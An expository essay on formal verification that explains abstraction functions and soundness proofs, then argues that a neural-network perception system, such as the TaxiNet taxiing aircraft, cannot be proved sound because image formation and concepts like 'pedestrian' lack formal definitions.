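# Learned perception as an abstraction function without a soundness proof

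## Abstraction functions and what it takes to prove one sound

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that no run of a computer system can do something its designers have ruled out, whereas a test checks only one run. Real systems have far too many states to list, so a verifier almost always reasons about a simplified description, such as "x is positive" instead of the value of x, or "aircraft left of the centre line" instead of the full physical scene. The full situation is the *concrete state*, and the simplified description is the *abstract state*. An *abstraction function* maps each concrete state, or each set of them, to an abstract state.

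A proof about descriptions is only as good as the fit between the descriptions and the things they describe. Computer scientists worked out how to prove that fit for programs in the 1970s. But a growing number of machines use a neural network to produce the description from a camera image, and the proof has a gap in those cases.

### Hoare's diagram

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare started from a programmer's problem. A programmer thinks about a set of names or a table of prices, while the machine holds arrays and bits. Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, gave a way to show that the bits behave like the table, and modestly called the work a "belated understanding and formalisation" of what earlier authors had done. He, Hoare and Sanders, in *Data Refinement Refined*, later summarised the method. The verifier first finds an invariant, a condition on the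 concrete data that holds after initialisation and that every operation preserves. The verifier then writes down an abstraction function A from concrete values to the abstract values they stand for, and proves for each operation that

A(concrete operation(x)) = abstract operation(A(x)).

Operating on the bits and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting first and then operating on the abstraction. The commuting diagram for this is a square with two routes from one corner to the opposite one.

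In *Functional Semantics of Modules*, Gannon, Hamlet and Mills (1984) gave the example of a program that stores a rational number as a pair of integers (N, D). The abstraction function A maps the pair to the fraction N/D, provided D is not zero. Different pairs can represent the same number, as (1, 2) and (2, 4) both represent a half. To raise a fraction to the power k, the program raises N and D to that power separately by repeated multiplication, and the diagram commutes because (N/D)ᵏ = Nᵏ/Dᵏ. They also proved, by induction on the length of the sequence, that any sequence of operations gives the answer the programmer expects if every operation's diagram commutes under the same A and A leaves built-in values unchanged. It is therefore enough to check each operation separately.

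Hoare's equation is too strict for systems in which one state may have several successors. He and colleagues therefore replaced the function with a relation R between abstract and concrete values, and the equation with an inclusion. If a concrete value represents an abstract value, every concrete value the program can reach from it must represent some result that the abstract operation allows. The abstract operation may also allow results that the program never produces.

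### The Cousots' two maps

Patrick and Radhia Cousot arrived at a similar inclusion while trying to automate program analysis. No machine can compute everything an arbitrary program might do, so *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) proposed computing with approximate properties and proving the approximation consistent with the language's formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each construct does.

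Their framework uses two maps. The abstraction map α takes a set of concrete states to its description. The concretization map γ goes the other way and takes a description to the set of all concrete states that fit it. Write a ⊑ b when description a is at least as precise as description b. The two maps belong together when

α(X) ⊑ a exactly when X ⊆ γ(a),

so that α(X) is the most precise description covering everything in X.

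Let F be the concrete step, which takes a set of states to all their possible successors, and let F♯ be the abstract step, which the verifier actually computes. The abstract step is *sound* when, for every description a,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

For an abstract step from a to be sound, whenever the real system moves from a concrete state that fits a, its new state must fit the description that the abstract step produces. Cousot (1996) stated the same requirement for whole programs, whose abstract semantics must contain the abstraction of their concrete semantics. A description that includes every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones is an *over-approximation*.

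Safety then carries over from the abstract system to the concrete one as follows.

1. Every possible starting state fits an initial description a₀.
2. The abstract step F♯ is sound.
3. The verifier finds a description I that covers a₀ and that the abstract step never leaves: a₀ ⊑ I and F♯(I) ⊑ I.
4. No unsafe state fits I.

The starting states lie in γ(a₀), and hence in γ(I). If the system is in a state in γ(I), then by soundness its next state lies in γ(F♯(I)), which is contained in γ(I). By induction, the system always stays in γ(I), which contains no unsafe states by the fourth premise.

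Computers are very good at establishing the third premise, which concerns only descriptions. The second premise is a claim about the concrete system, and the rest of the calculation won't reveal a mistake in it. The tool can still find an I, and the induction can still work on paper, even though the real system behaves differently.

Over-approximation can cause false alarms. If I includes an unsafe state that the real system can never reach, the proof fails even though the system is safe. The online overview *Abstract Interpretation* points out that, because of undecidability, no tool can avoid false alarms on every program, and that unsound tools are easy to build. Verifiers accept false alarms because the opposite error, leaving a behaviour out of the description, voids the proof.

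### Positive plus positive

A simple abstraction keeps only the sign of a number. Cousot (1999), in *Abstraction in abstract interpretation*, uses the expression x × x + y × y, which evaluates to 34 when x is 5 and y is −3. If the values are replaced by their signs, x × x is positive times positive and y × y is negative times negative, so both products are positive and so is their sum. The analysis loses the exact value but still shows that the result is above zero.

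The descriptions here are "negative", "zero", "positive" and "any", with γ(positive) = {1, 2, 3, …}. The map α sends {3, 8} to "positive" and {−2, 5} to "any". The rule "positive plus positive is positive" is sound over the mathematical integers. Two positive integers sum to at least 2, so the possible sums are {2, 3, 4, …}, a subset of γ(positive). The description over-approximates slightly because it includes 1, which is not the sum of two positive integers.

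Suppose the addition runs on a machine that stores signed integers in eight bits, which can represent the numbers from −128 to 127. On most hardware, a result outside that range wraps around by 256, so the machine stores 100 + 100 as 200 − 256 = −56. Both inputs are positive but the output is not, so the inclusion fails. A program that adds two positive lengths and uses the sum as an array position would pass the sign analysis and then, with these inputs, look up position −56.

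The two cases use the same abstraction but define "+" differently on the concrete side, and even small differences in that definition can affect soundness. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) uses one axiom to distinguish infinite from finite arithmetic, and distinguishes three treatments of overflow by further axioms about the value of max + 1, where max is the largest integer the machine represents. Of these three, only wrapping makes the sign rule unsound. If the machine halts on overflow, 100 + 100 has no result for the description to leave out. If it holds the result at its maximum, the answer is 127, which is positive, so the rule holds.

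The verifier can also repair the sign rule by changing the abstract analysis. If positive plus positive yields "any", the analysis is sound on the wrapping machine but proves almost nothing, since every addition raises an alarm. A finer abstraction that tracks ranges can prove more. If two numbers are between 1 and 50, their sum is between 2 and 100, so it cannot overflow and is positive on every one of these machines. The verifier can choose between these repairs only because the machine's arithmetic is defined exactly, so each repair can be checked against that definition.

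The fraction example has the same weakness. Gannon and colleagues acknowledged that their definitions ignore overflow, and added that they could define the operations precisely for any particular implementation of the language, but that this would complicate the proofs. Their theorem is true of the integers they defined but false of the eight-bit machine, where their procedure would compute the fifth power of 3/2 as −13/32 because 3⁵ = 243 wraps to −13.

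An abstraction can be sound only relative to a formal definition of the concrete side. The Cousots' method starts with this definition. As Cousot (2000) describes it, one first defines the program's executions formally, then designs an approximation of that semantics and uses it to check the specification. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, still describes the theory as proving computing systems correct by sound approximation of their semantics.

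### An aircraft on a taxiway

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of an airport taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) describes the system and analyses a simplified model of it. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway. From each photograph, a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A controller turns these two estimates into a steering action, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position. This cycle is a *closed loop*, so a wrong estimate changes where the aircraft goes and therefore changes the next image.

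The network has 24 layers, which is modest by present standards. For safety, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, beyond which it is off the taxiway, and its heading error must stay within 35 degrees, beyond which it would be hard to manoeuvre.

To check such requirements Păsăreanu and colleagues used *model checking*, an automatic method that explores the states a finite model can reach. They cut the cross-track error into five zones (centre, left, far left, right, far right) and the heading error into three (straight, pointing left, pointing right), which gives fifteen ordinary states, and they added error states. The model checker also needs to know what is true in each state, and for this a model has a *labelling function*

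L : S → 2^AP,

where S is the set of states, AP is a set of atomic statements such as "off the taxiway", and L(s) is the set of those statements that hold in state s. The property to be checked mentions only atomic statements, so the labels are the only contact between the property and the model. In the taxiing model the error label for cross-track error applies exactly when the distance exceeds 8 metres, and the checker computes the probability that the aircraft ever reaches a state with that label.

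For safety to carry over from the abstract system to the concrete one, every abstract state that covers an off-taxiway concrete state must be labeled "off the taxiway". This is the fourth premise of the safety argument in another notation.

Inside a model, L is correct by definition, because the modeller sets the limit at 8 metres and the state includes the distance. When a network produces the label "left of the centre line" from a photograph, the label is a claim about an actual aircraft and can be false. In the taxiing study, the network placed none of the test images in an error state, but Păsăreanu and colleagues noted that the system can still reach one, because the error label depends on the aircraft's true position, not the network's estimate.

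### A network under verification and a network as the abstraction

Two quite different lines of research use the terms "abstraction" and "neural network" together, and readers can easily mistake a result in one for a result in the other.

In one of them the network is the concrete system and the verifier abstracts it. Take a single artificial neuron that outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative, with inputs a and b anywhere between 0 and 1. The quantity 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. Repeat this through every layer and the result is a range that contains every output the network can produce for a given range of inputs. Soundness is provable here because the concrete side is fully written down: the weights are a list of numbers and the operations are arithmetic. (The lesson of the eight-bit machine still applies, since a proof over the real numbers needs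 some allowance for the rounding a processor performs.)

In the other, the network *is* the abstraction function, or most of it. Like Hoare's A, it maps a concrete side to an abstract one, here from the scene in front of the camera to the pair of numbers the controller receives. But A exists only in the proof and Hoare's program never evaluates it, whereas TaxiNet runs on every iteration of the loop and its output steers the aircraft.

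A proof about the network alone does not show whether its output fits the scene. Suppose a verifier proves that no small change to the pixels moves TaxiNet's estimate by more than ten centimetres. A network that returned "zero metres, zero degrees" for every image would pass the same test. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between verifying isolated networks and assuring the safety of the system that contains them.

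Some notation makes the difference exact. Let s be the physical state that matters for safety, here the aircraft's position and heading, and let e stand for the surrounding conditions, such as light, weather, the paint on the tarmac and the state of the lens. The *image-formation function* g maps s and e to an image. The *perception function* h is the network, which maps an image to an estimate. The controller therefore acts on

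h(g(s, e)).

Research on verifying networks concerns h. An abstraction function from the world to symbols is h and g together. (Letters vary between papers. For Hsieh and colleagues g is the controller; Păsăreanu and colleagues write c for the camera and p for the network, and their α is a table of probabilities that replaces both.)

Since h and g together are too complicated to reason about, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the pair by something simpler: a set-valued function that gives, for each state, all the outputs perception might return. Call it M, the *perception contract*. Their version may also depend on e; in the plainest form M(s) is a set of allowed estimates for state s, and the real system satisfies the contract when

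h(g(s, e)) ∈ M(s) for every state s and all conditions e.

If the loop is safe whichever estimate from M(s) the controller receives, and the real estimate is always in M(s), then the real loop is safe by the same induction as before.

The taxiing model shows which readings such a contract has to exclude. The controller maps each of the fifteen possible readings to one of three actions. When the aircraft is in the far-left zone and pointing left, only a right turn is safe, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left pushes its heading past the limit. Five readings produce a right turn: centre and pointing left, or either of the two left zones combined with straight or pointing left. A contract that keeps the model safe can allow at most those five in this state. It can therefore allow the network to confuse "left" with "far left", but it must exclude the reading "centre,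 straight".

Working out those five readings by hand takes a few minutes and requires no images. The membership condition can't be checked this way, because it covers everything g can turn into an image, and g, unlike the arithmetic of an eight-bit machine, has no formal definition. Hsieh and colleagues remarked that replacing perception with M shifts the problem to proving that M is an abstraction of perception. They did not attempt a formal proof and offered statistical evidence instead.

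## Why the proof cannot be given for a network that reads images

The contract condition h(g(s, e)) ∈ M(s) is one version of a more general requirement. Write Acc(s) for the set of acceptable outputs, however chosen, when the physical state is s. Camera and network together are sound when

h(g(s, e)) ∈ Acc(s) for every state s and all conditions e.

A perception contract defines Acc(s) as the set of outputs that keep the loop safe. A stricter definition accepts only outputs that are true of the scene. In the Cousots' notation, an output a is true of s when s ∈ γ(a), so the condition becomes s ∈ γ(h(g(s, e))), which means the actual scene must be one of the scenes that fit the network's description. A car's detector that outputs either "pedestrian" or "clear" must therefore output "pedestrian" whenever someone is in the road ahead, regardless of the person's clothing, the hour or the windscreen.

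### The argument in four premises

The case against a proof goes as follows.

1. To prove that something holds for every concrete state, one needs a formal definition of the concrete states and of every function in the statement.
2. The concrete states here are physical scenes, and nobody has a formal definition of all of them.
3. The image-formation function g has no complete definition.
4. For a concept such as "pedestrian", nobody can define in pixels which output is acceptable.

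Verification requires its inputs to be defined. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim to be proved as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M has property P when it runs in environment E. E need not be predictable. Engineers verifying a device driver can let its environment do anything within stated limits, and the proof then covers every case. Seshia and colleagues point out that this works because the interface between such a system and its environment is well defined.

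A street has no such interface. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list the variables to model, let alone everything those variables might do. The full concrete state is the pair (s, e). The state s is often simple, just two numbers for the taxiing aircraft, but e covers everything else about the scene and has no definition. A verifier could let e take any value, as with the device driver, but Seshia and colleagues expect this to produce so many spurious alarms that verification becomes useless. With a camera, if e may include any pattern of light in front of the lens, every image is possible in every state, and no useful network can pass.

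Hsieh and colleagues wrote that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about their sensor function, which is g here, because engineers may not know all the conditions that affect the image, the conditions may change over time, and nobody knows exactly how they affect it. Taken literally, this is too strong. Perspective geometry determines where the edges of a runway appear in a picture, and some attempts to define g start from such facts, but these definitions are partial. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) still start from the premise that no analytical model maps a physical state to a camera image, and they note that the geometric approach struggles outside structured settings such as runways and marked lanes.

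A proof that the network is correct on every possible image would not need g, but nearly all possible images look like static and have no right answer to check the network's output against. TaxiNet's input consists of 216,000 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits. *CAMUS* (2019), which proposes simulators as a source of specifications, starts from the same difficulty: every matrix of pixel values is technically an image, few of them make sense, and "one cannot describe which ones". The images that matter are the ones g can produce, so describing them would already partly describe g.

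A soundness proof also needs a formal specification of which outputs are acceptable. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) says that correct classification of pedestrians is impossible to specify formally in any form that verification tools could use. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing systems that use learned perception, is slightly more cautious and calls a formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for self-driving cars, explains that engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody has a short, explicit statement of which output belongs to which input, and that with one they could have written ordinary code.

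Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, tried to fill this gap for an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint. They trained an extra component, attached near the network's output, to recognise whether an input has the property. The verifier can use this component as a formal stand-in for the property, but the component learned from examples, so someone still has to show that it recognises the property correctly.

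The pixel definition is missing partly because g is missing. With a complete g and a physical definition of a pedestrian, we could define the pedestrian images as those that g produces from scenes containing a pedestrian. Only g is missing for "left of the centre line", which is easy to define physically, but the physical definition of "pedestrian" is also unsettled. For example, it is unclear whether a cyclist pushing her bicycle counts as one. Who should settle that definition is a separate problem.

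Seshia and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by specifying the whole car instead of its detector. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write such a specification for an automatic braking system:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

G means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and Δ is the minimum distance it must keep from objects around it. The formula doesn't mention pedestrians or pixels, so it can be written without defining "pedestrian". But to prove that the car obeys it, a verifier must follow the loop from the scene through the camera to the brakes, which requires g. The system-level specification removes the fourth premise but not the other three.

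### Three meanings of "cannot be proved"

Researchers who write that perception cannot be proved sound may mean that nobody has found a proof. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the statement is exact and someone could still prove it.

They may also mean that the statement is empirical, like "every bolt in this crate will carry two tonnes". The claim is clear, but supporting it takes measurements on bolts, and a proof could only be about a model of a bolt. Or they may mean that nobody can write the statement down precisely enough for a proof to begin. Better tools help only in the first case. An empirical statement needs evidence, and if nobody can write the statement down precisely, someone has to decide what the words mean.

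The premise that proofs need definitions supports none of these readings by itself, but it explains why the gaps in the other premises matter. The soundness condition is empirical because the concrete states are physical scenes. The missing definition of g supports the same reading, as long as g is just a name for whatever the camera does. For TaxiNet, the condition is then meaningful, and its truth depends on facts about tarmac, light and lenses. However, a verifier needs g as a formula, and nobody can write the condition down completely in that form. The missing definition of "pedestrian" has a stronger effect, because it prevents anyone from writing the condition down even with g left as a name.

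A verification tool that could handle networks of any size would still leave g undefined. None of the four premises supports the claim that a proof exists and nobody has found it yet, which people usually make with the size of the networks in mind. Cheng and colleagues mention networks with millions of neurons, and *Certified Control* lists the limits of verification tools as a second obstacle, separate from the missing specification. Tools can now handle larger inputs. In 2020 Serrano and colleagues analysed a small perception network on images of 16 by 16 pixels, and Geng and colleagues now work with images of about 96 by 96, or 36 times as many pixels. In both cases a learned image generator replaced the camera.

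The difficulty of specifying correct perception is easy to confuse with the limits of current verification tools. In their 2021 paper, Hsieh and colleagues said that correctness of perception is hard if not impossible to specify. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, the version that Hsieh, Li and colleagues published in 2022, describes the formal link between the real perception system and its simplified model as "well beyond available verification techniques" and calls the proof at least as hard as verifying a neural network. That is true, but it suggests that better tools will solve the problem. Better tools would not resolve the difficulty with the sensor function, which the 2022 paper still notes.

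Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, give two reasons, in different places, why nobody can prove that a network meets its contract. One is that no formal specification defines which images correspond to which true state, so the claim cannot be written down. The other is that nobody can model the real environment and sensors effectively, so the claim is empirical. They therefore prove only that the system is safe if the model of the environment covers everything the real environment does and the camera and network meet the contract. Logic tools can check that the contract is strong enough, but Astorga and colleagues rely on testing and monitoring for the claim that the real system meets it.

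In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) accept from the start that the question is empirical. They treat e as a random draw from an unknown probability distribution. They define a sound abstraction as one that contains the true system's behaviour, and a statistically sound abstraction as one that contains it with a stated confidence that depends on the sample. They aim for the second because the distribution is unknown and the sample is finite.

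One might object that every proof about a machine is empirical in the end. The eight-bit adder is a piece of silicon, and no theorem guarantees that a particular chip adds correctly. This is right, but the adder has a definition. Engineers designed the circuit to meet it, and a proof can connect the circuit diagram to the definition. The empirical question that remains is whether the silicon matches the diagram. Nobody designed streets or sunlight to match a definition, so for a camera the empirical question covers the whole path from the scene to the pixel values. (Ordinary sensors such as altimeters fall somewhere in between.)

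### A person and a photograph of a person

In some cases the soundness condition is worse than unprovable, because it is false for every possible network. Suppose two scenes, (s₁, e₁) and (s₂, e₂), produce the same image i, and no output is acceptable in both:

g(s₁, e₁) = g(s₂, e₂) = i and Acc(s₁) ∩ Acc(s₂) = ∅.

Then every function h from images to outputs is wrong in at least one of the two scenes, because h(i) is a single output, and if it lies in Acc(s₁) it does not lie in Acc(s₂).

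Suppose a woman stands at the kerb, and later someone puts a life-size photograph of her in the same spot, lit so that the camera records exactly the same pixel values. The correct outputs are "person" and "picture". However many examples it was trained on, a deterministic network receives the same numbers both times and returns the same answer, so it is wrong at least once. Randomness doesn't help. If the network answers "person" with probability p and "picture" otherwise, it is wrong about the photograph with probability p and about the woman with probability 1 − p, so its chance of error is at least a half in one of the two cases.

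One pair of scenes that share an image is enough for this argument, even without a definition of g, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about all scenes. For some networks, the images need not be identical. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from i by less than a certain amount, and suppose the photograph produces such an image. Then the network provably gives the woman and the photograph the same label.

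Facial recognition systems can mistake pictures of people for people. In November 2018, a system at a crossing in the Chinese city of Ningbo wrongly identified the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu as a jaywalker. Li reported in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* that the system had picked up her face from an advertisement on a bus, and that her photograph was displayed on a huge public screen. The police deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the system to reduce false recognitions, but Engadget's *Chinese facial recognition confuses bus ad with jaywalker* (2018) noted that it was unclear what they could have done about this specific problem.

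The full frame presumably showed a good deal of the bus, so a better function of the same pixels could have got it right. The impossibility result therefore probably doesn't cover this case. It applies only when two scenes that require different answers produce the same image, and better software cannot help there.

The result also applies wherever a sharp line separates two symbols. Two aircraft, one a thousandth of a millimetre left of the centre line and the other the same distance right, will almost certainly produce the same image, because a pixel records only a limited number of brightness levels. If "left" is the only acceptable output for one and "right" for the other, every network is unsound. If both answers are accepted within a few centimetres of the line, the two sets of acceptable outputs overlap and the argument no longer applies.

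Astorga and colleagues met this problem with a lane-keeping car. They first considered a proof that relied on the car always moving towards the centre of the lane. But when the car is very close to the centre, even extremely accurate perception may locate it on the wrong side of the centre line, and the controller then steers it the wrong way. So they required this movement only when the car is far enough from the centre. The woman and the photograph are not neighbouring points on a scale, so no such margin can be used for them.

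### Sound answers that say little

The network could instead output "person or picture". This is true of both scenes, so it is sound for this pair, but it gives the controller less information. To be safe, the controller must treat the object as a person, so the car also brakes for pictures of people in advertisements. A false alarm in program analysis may waste someone's afternoon, but an unnecessary stop on the road can be dangerous if another car is close behind.

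Hsieh and colleagues describe two extremes for a perception contract M. At one extreme, M allows every output in every state. This is the least informative contract, and it is always sound because any network satisfies it, even a broken one, but it is no use for proving safety. In the taxiing model, it would allow the reading "centre, straight", which a safe contract has to exclude. At the other extreme, M allows exactly what the real system outputs. That contract is also sound by construction, but it is as hard to analyse as the system it was meant to simplify.

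Between these extremes there is a best sound answer to an image i, namely the set of all states that could have produced it:

{ s : g(s, e) = i for some e }.

A sound answer must include every state that could have produced the image, because any of them may be the real one. To work out this set, we need to know g, which describes how the camera forms an image from a state. Even "person or picture" is sound only if nothing else can look the same, and a mannequin or a reflection in a shop window might. Ruling out a state requires showing that it cannot produce the image, which is a claim about g. Without some assumption about g, the only answer anyone can prove sound is "anything", which tells the controller nothing about the scene.

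### Several frames or a second sensor

An engineer would not leave the car with one photograph. As the car moves, nearer parts of a real body shift against farther parts, while a flat print shows no such shift. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would find a flat surface where a body should be. Formally, the network now receives a list of readings

G(s, e) = (g₁(s, e), g₂(s, e), …),

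with s and e covering the whole interval over which the readings arrive. Two scenes are indistinguishable only if they agree in every entry. Far fewer pairs do, which is a good practical reason to add sensors. A mannequin in a coat might still pass both tests, and a thermal camera might then give it away.

But the impossibility result also holds for G. If two scenes give the same readings on every sensor but need different outputs, any function of those readings is wrong on at least one of them. Engineers can search for such pairs and find fewer each time they add a sensor. To prove that none remain, they would need to define G. This requires defining g for the camera, which is still undefined, and a function for each added sensor, such as one for laser pulses in heavy rain or on black cloth.

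### Proofs about the network alone

Researchers do prove properties of the network h on its own, most commonly *local robustness*. In their survey of specifications, Seshia and colleagues define it roughly as follows: for a fixed image x, if a change δ is smaller than a bound β, then h(x + δ) is not one of the wrong answers an attacker might aim for. The variables stand for images and changes to images, not scenes. When the requirement is only that the label stays the same, any network that satisfies this requirement will still satisfy it after someone swaps its labels "pedestrian" and "clear" throughout.

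If the verifier starts from an image that a person has labelled correctly, the swapped network fails, but the proof then covers only images very close to that one. Serrano and colleagues comment that we cannot learn from such results which images, in general, the network is likely to get right.

The survey also gives a global version, in which any two images that are close to each other must receive similar outputs. This is too strong for a network that outputs labels, where "similar" can only mean "the same". A picture with a pedestrian can be turned into one without by changing one colour value by one level at a time, which takes at most about 55 million steps for images of TaxiNet's size. If each step is small enough to count as close, the label may not change at any step, so both pictures must get the same label. The same argument applies to any two pictures, so only a network that gives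 every image the same label satisfies the property. To make the property usable, a verifier would have to limit it to images that make sense, and *CAMUS* says nobody can describe that set.

Seshia and colleagues suggest a property that brings back the scene, which they call *semantic robustness*. It requires the network to give similar outputs for similar scenes, and a function R, which they call rendering, turns each scene into an image. R plays the role of g, but they leave it abstract and note that much work remains on characterising it. Even with R, the property requires only consistent outputs, so the network with swapped labels would also satisfy it. Serrano and colleagues required correct outputs, namely distance estimates within 25 centimetres of the true value. To make that provable, they trained a second network to draw the images, and they state their result as correctness "modulo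 the learned decoder".

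## How a learned detector differs from a calibrated sensor

Altimeters and thermometers also connect computers to a world that nobody has formally defined, and for decades engineers have verified software that depends on them. So one could fairly object that the missing proof for cameras is nothing new, and that a camera whose images are processed by a neural network is just another sensor.

### What a correctness proof compares

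On 5 October 1960, radar at the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) concluded that proving the station's programs correct would not have prevented the alarm.

Smith drew three boxes for the computer, the model and the world. Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model, and a proof shows that the program agrees with the specification. He wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The model at Thule left out the moon, so the program could have met its specification and still raised the alarm. Smith wrote that we have no theory of the link between model and world. Simulations don't test this link, because programmers build them from models too, so he put more trust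 in long use in the real setting. Nancy Leveson made a similar point in a later column, which egdaylight quotes on a blog, that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, because a program is a causal model of that structure. Some computer scientists objected that nobody had claimed verification could give an absolute guarantee about hardware. That was a little unfair to Fetzer, because Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text.

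Decades later, Ladkin's mailing-list post *Fetzer* (2019) refuted in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify a real program. Verification compares a program with a specification, so if every program meets the specification, the proof takes a single step. But such a specification rules nothing out, like the perception contract that allows every output.

The objector is therefore right that any useful proof about a physical system needs a premise about the physical world, which the proof cannot establish. But some of these premises have better support than others, and some are hard even to state.

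### Rules for recognising things

Pamela Zave says that *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, her 1997 paper with Michael Jackson, shows the environment to be "the only thing" that matters for requirements. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page takes its definitions from that paper. A *designation* informally describes what a basic formal term refers to in the environment, while a *definition* formally builds a new term from existing ones.

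Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines the designation Mother(x, y) as holding when x is the genetic mother of y. The wording "natural mother" would have left it unclear whether a surrogate mother counts. Careful wording reduces the number of such hard cases but never removes them all. The remaining cases leave an "error factor" between the world and its description, and Jackson warns that no claim about the system meeting its requirements can be more accurate than this error factor allows.

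Jackson writes the whole argument as

E, S ⊢ R,

where E states facts about the environment, S specifies the machine, and the requirement R must follow from the two. In his lift example, E includes the fact that a floor sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. E also includes the fact that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. If the program cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The deduction is easy, and everything it assumes about steel and cables is in E.

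Jackson advises choosing as basic terms only things that people can recognise reliably. For example, airline software should not treat "flight" as basic, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can make the same flight. It can treat take-offs and landings as basic and define a trip in terms of them.

The designer of a pedestrian detector can't easily follow this advice. The car needs to detect people, and "pedestrian" has no such definition in simpler terms. Engineers using Jackson's method can also read the recognition rule and argue about its wording, but a detector's rule is spread over its weights.

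During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve. A learned detector might similarly respond to something that usually accompanies people, such as an upright shape beside a kerb. An engineer could have found the indicator's fault by tracing the wires, but examining a network's weights seldom gives such a clear answer.

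### Where the error bound goes

Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, give the link to the world a definite place in the proof. Their *four-variable model* describes a system by its monitored quantities m, such as the temperature of a tank; its inputs i, the values in the computer's input registers; its outputs o, the values in its output registers; and its controlled quantities c, such as the power of a heater. Each is a function of time. Five relations connect them:

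- NAT(m, c) holds if nature allows m and c together.
- REQ(m, c) holds if the system should permit c when the monitored quantities are m.
- IN(m, i) holds if the input devices could produce i from m.
- SOF(i, o) holds if the software could produce o from i.
- OUT(o, c) holds if the output devices could produce c from o.

The software is acceptable when, for all m, i, o and c,

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

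In other words, whatever the sensors, software and output devices can together bring about, within what nature allows, must be something the requirements permit.

A thermometer's error bound belongs in IN. Parnas and Madey make IN a relation instead of a function because measurement is imprecise, so one temperature can give several readings. Suppose a heater must be off whenever the tank is above 80 °C, and the thermometer is accurate to half a degree, so that IN(m, i) means |i − m| ≤ 0.5, where m is the tank's temperature and i is the reading. A program that switches the heater off only at readings of 80 or more is unacceptable, because a tank at 80.3 °C may read 79.9. If we ignore delays, the program becomes acceptable when it switches the heater off at every reading above 79.5, since m > 80 implies i > 79.5.

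For a camera, whether the network belongs to SOF or IN depends on what we count as the input. If the input is the image, the network belongs to SOF, and IN must describe image formation, which nobody can write down completely. If the input is the network's output, the camera and network together are the input device, and IN relates the presence of a person in the road to the outputs "pedestrian" and "clear". This IN is the same as the perception contract M, where M(s) is the set of outputs i for which IN(s, i) holds.

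If the designer admits in IN that the detector can miss people for any length of time, then "clear" is a possible input when someone is in the road. REQ requires braking then, so acceptable software must brake on "clear" as well as on "pedestrian", and the car can never drive. The heater program handles an error of half a degree by switching off half a degree early, but there is no such margin between "pedestrian" and "clear". If the designer could show that the detector never misses a person for more than three frames in a row, the software could wait for a fourth consecutive "clear" frame before driving, but that limit is a new claim about the world and needs its own support.

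The designer could instead write an IN in which a person always produces "pedestrian", which makes the proof easy. But when the detector misses someone, IN is false, and any behaviour of the software then satisfies the condition above. Parnas and Madey explain that a device is broken in such cases and the software cannot be required to meet the requirements. They suggest adding "fail-soft" versions, with a weaker IN and a weaker REQ, to cover broken devices. This suits a probe with a snapped wire, but a detector that misses a woman in a dark coat may have nothing broken in it. Its lens and weights may be the same as when it detected other people correctly.

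Engineers have used the four-variable model on projects including the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft and the redesigned shutdown system of the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario. *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model* (Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, 2013) describes these projects and shows that the 1995 condition is too weak, because it accepts a system that fails to respond to some inputs. A missing response cannot violate REQ. The paper's stronger condition requires a permitted response for every input the sensor might deliver.

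In one of their examples, a converter turns 2.49 volts into the number 127, and the software doubles it to 254, which just fits in eight bits. But the converter is accurate only to ±0.03 volts, so it may deliver anything from 125 to 129, and doubling 128 gives 256, which does not fit. The original condition accepts this program because some of the possible readings give the right result, while the stronger one rejects it. An engineer who had left the converter's error out of IN would have missed the overflow.

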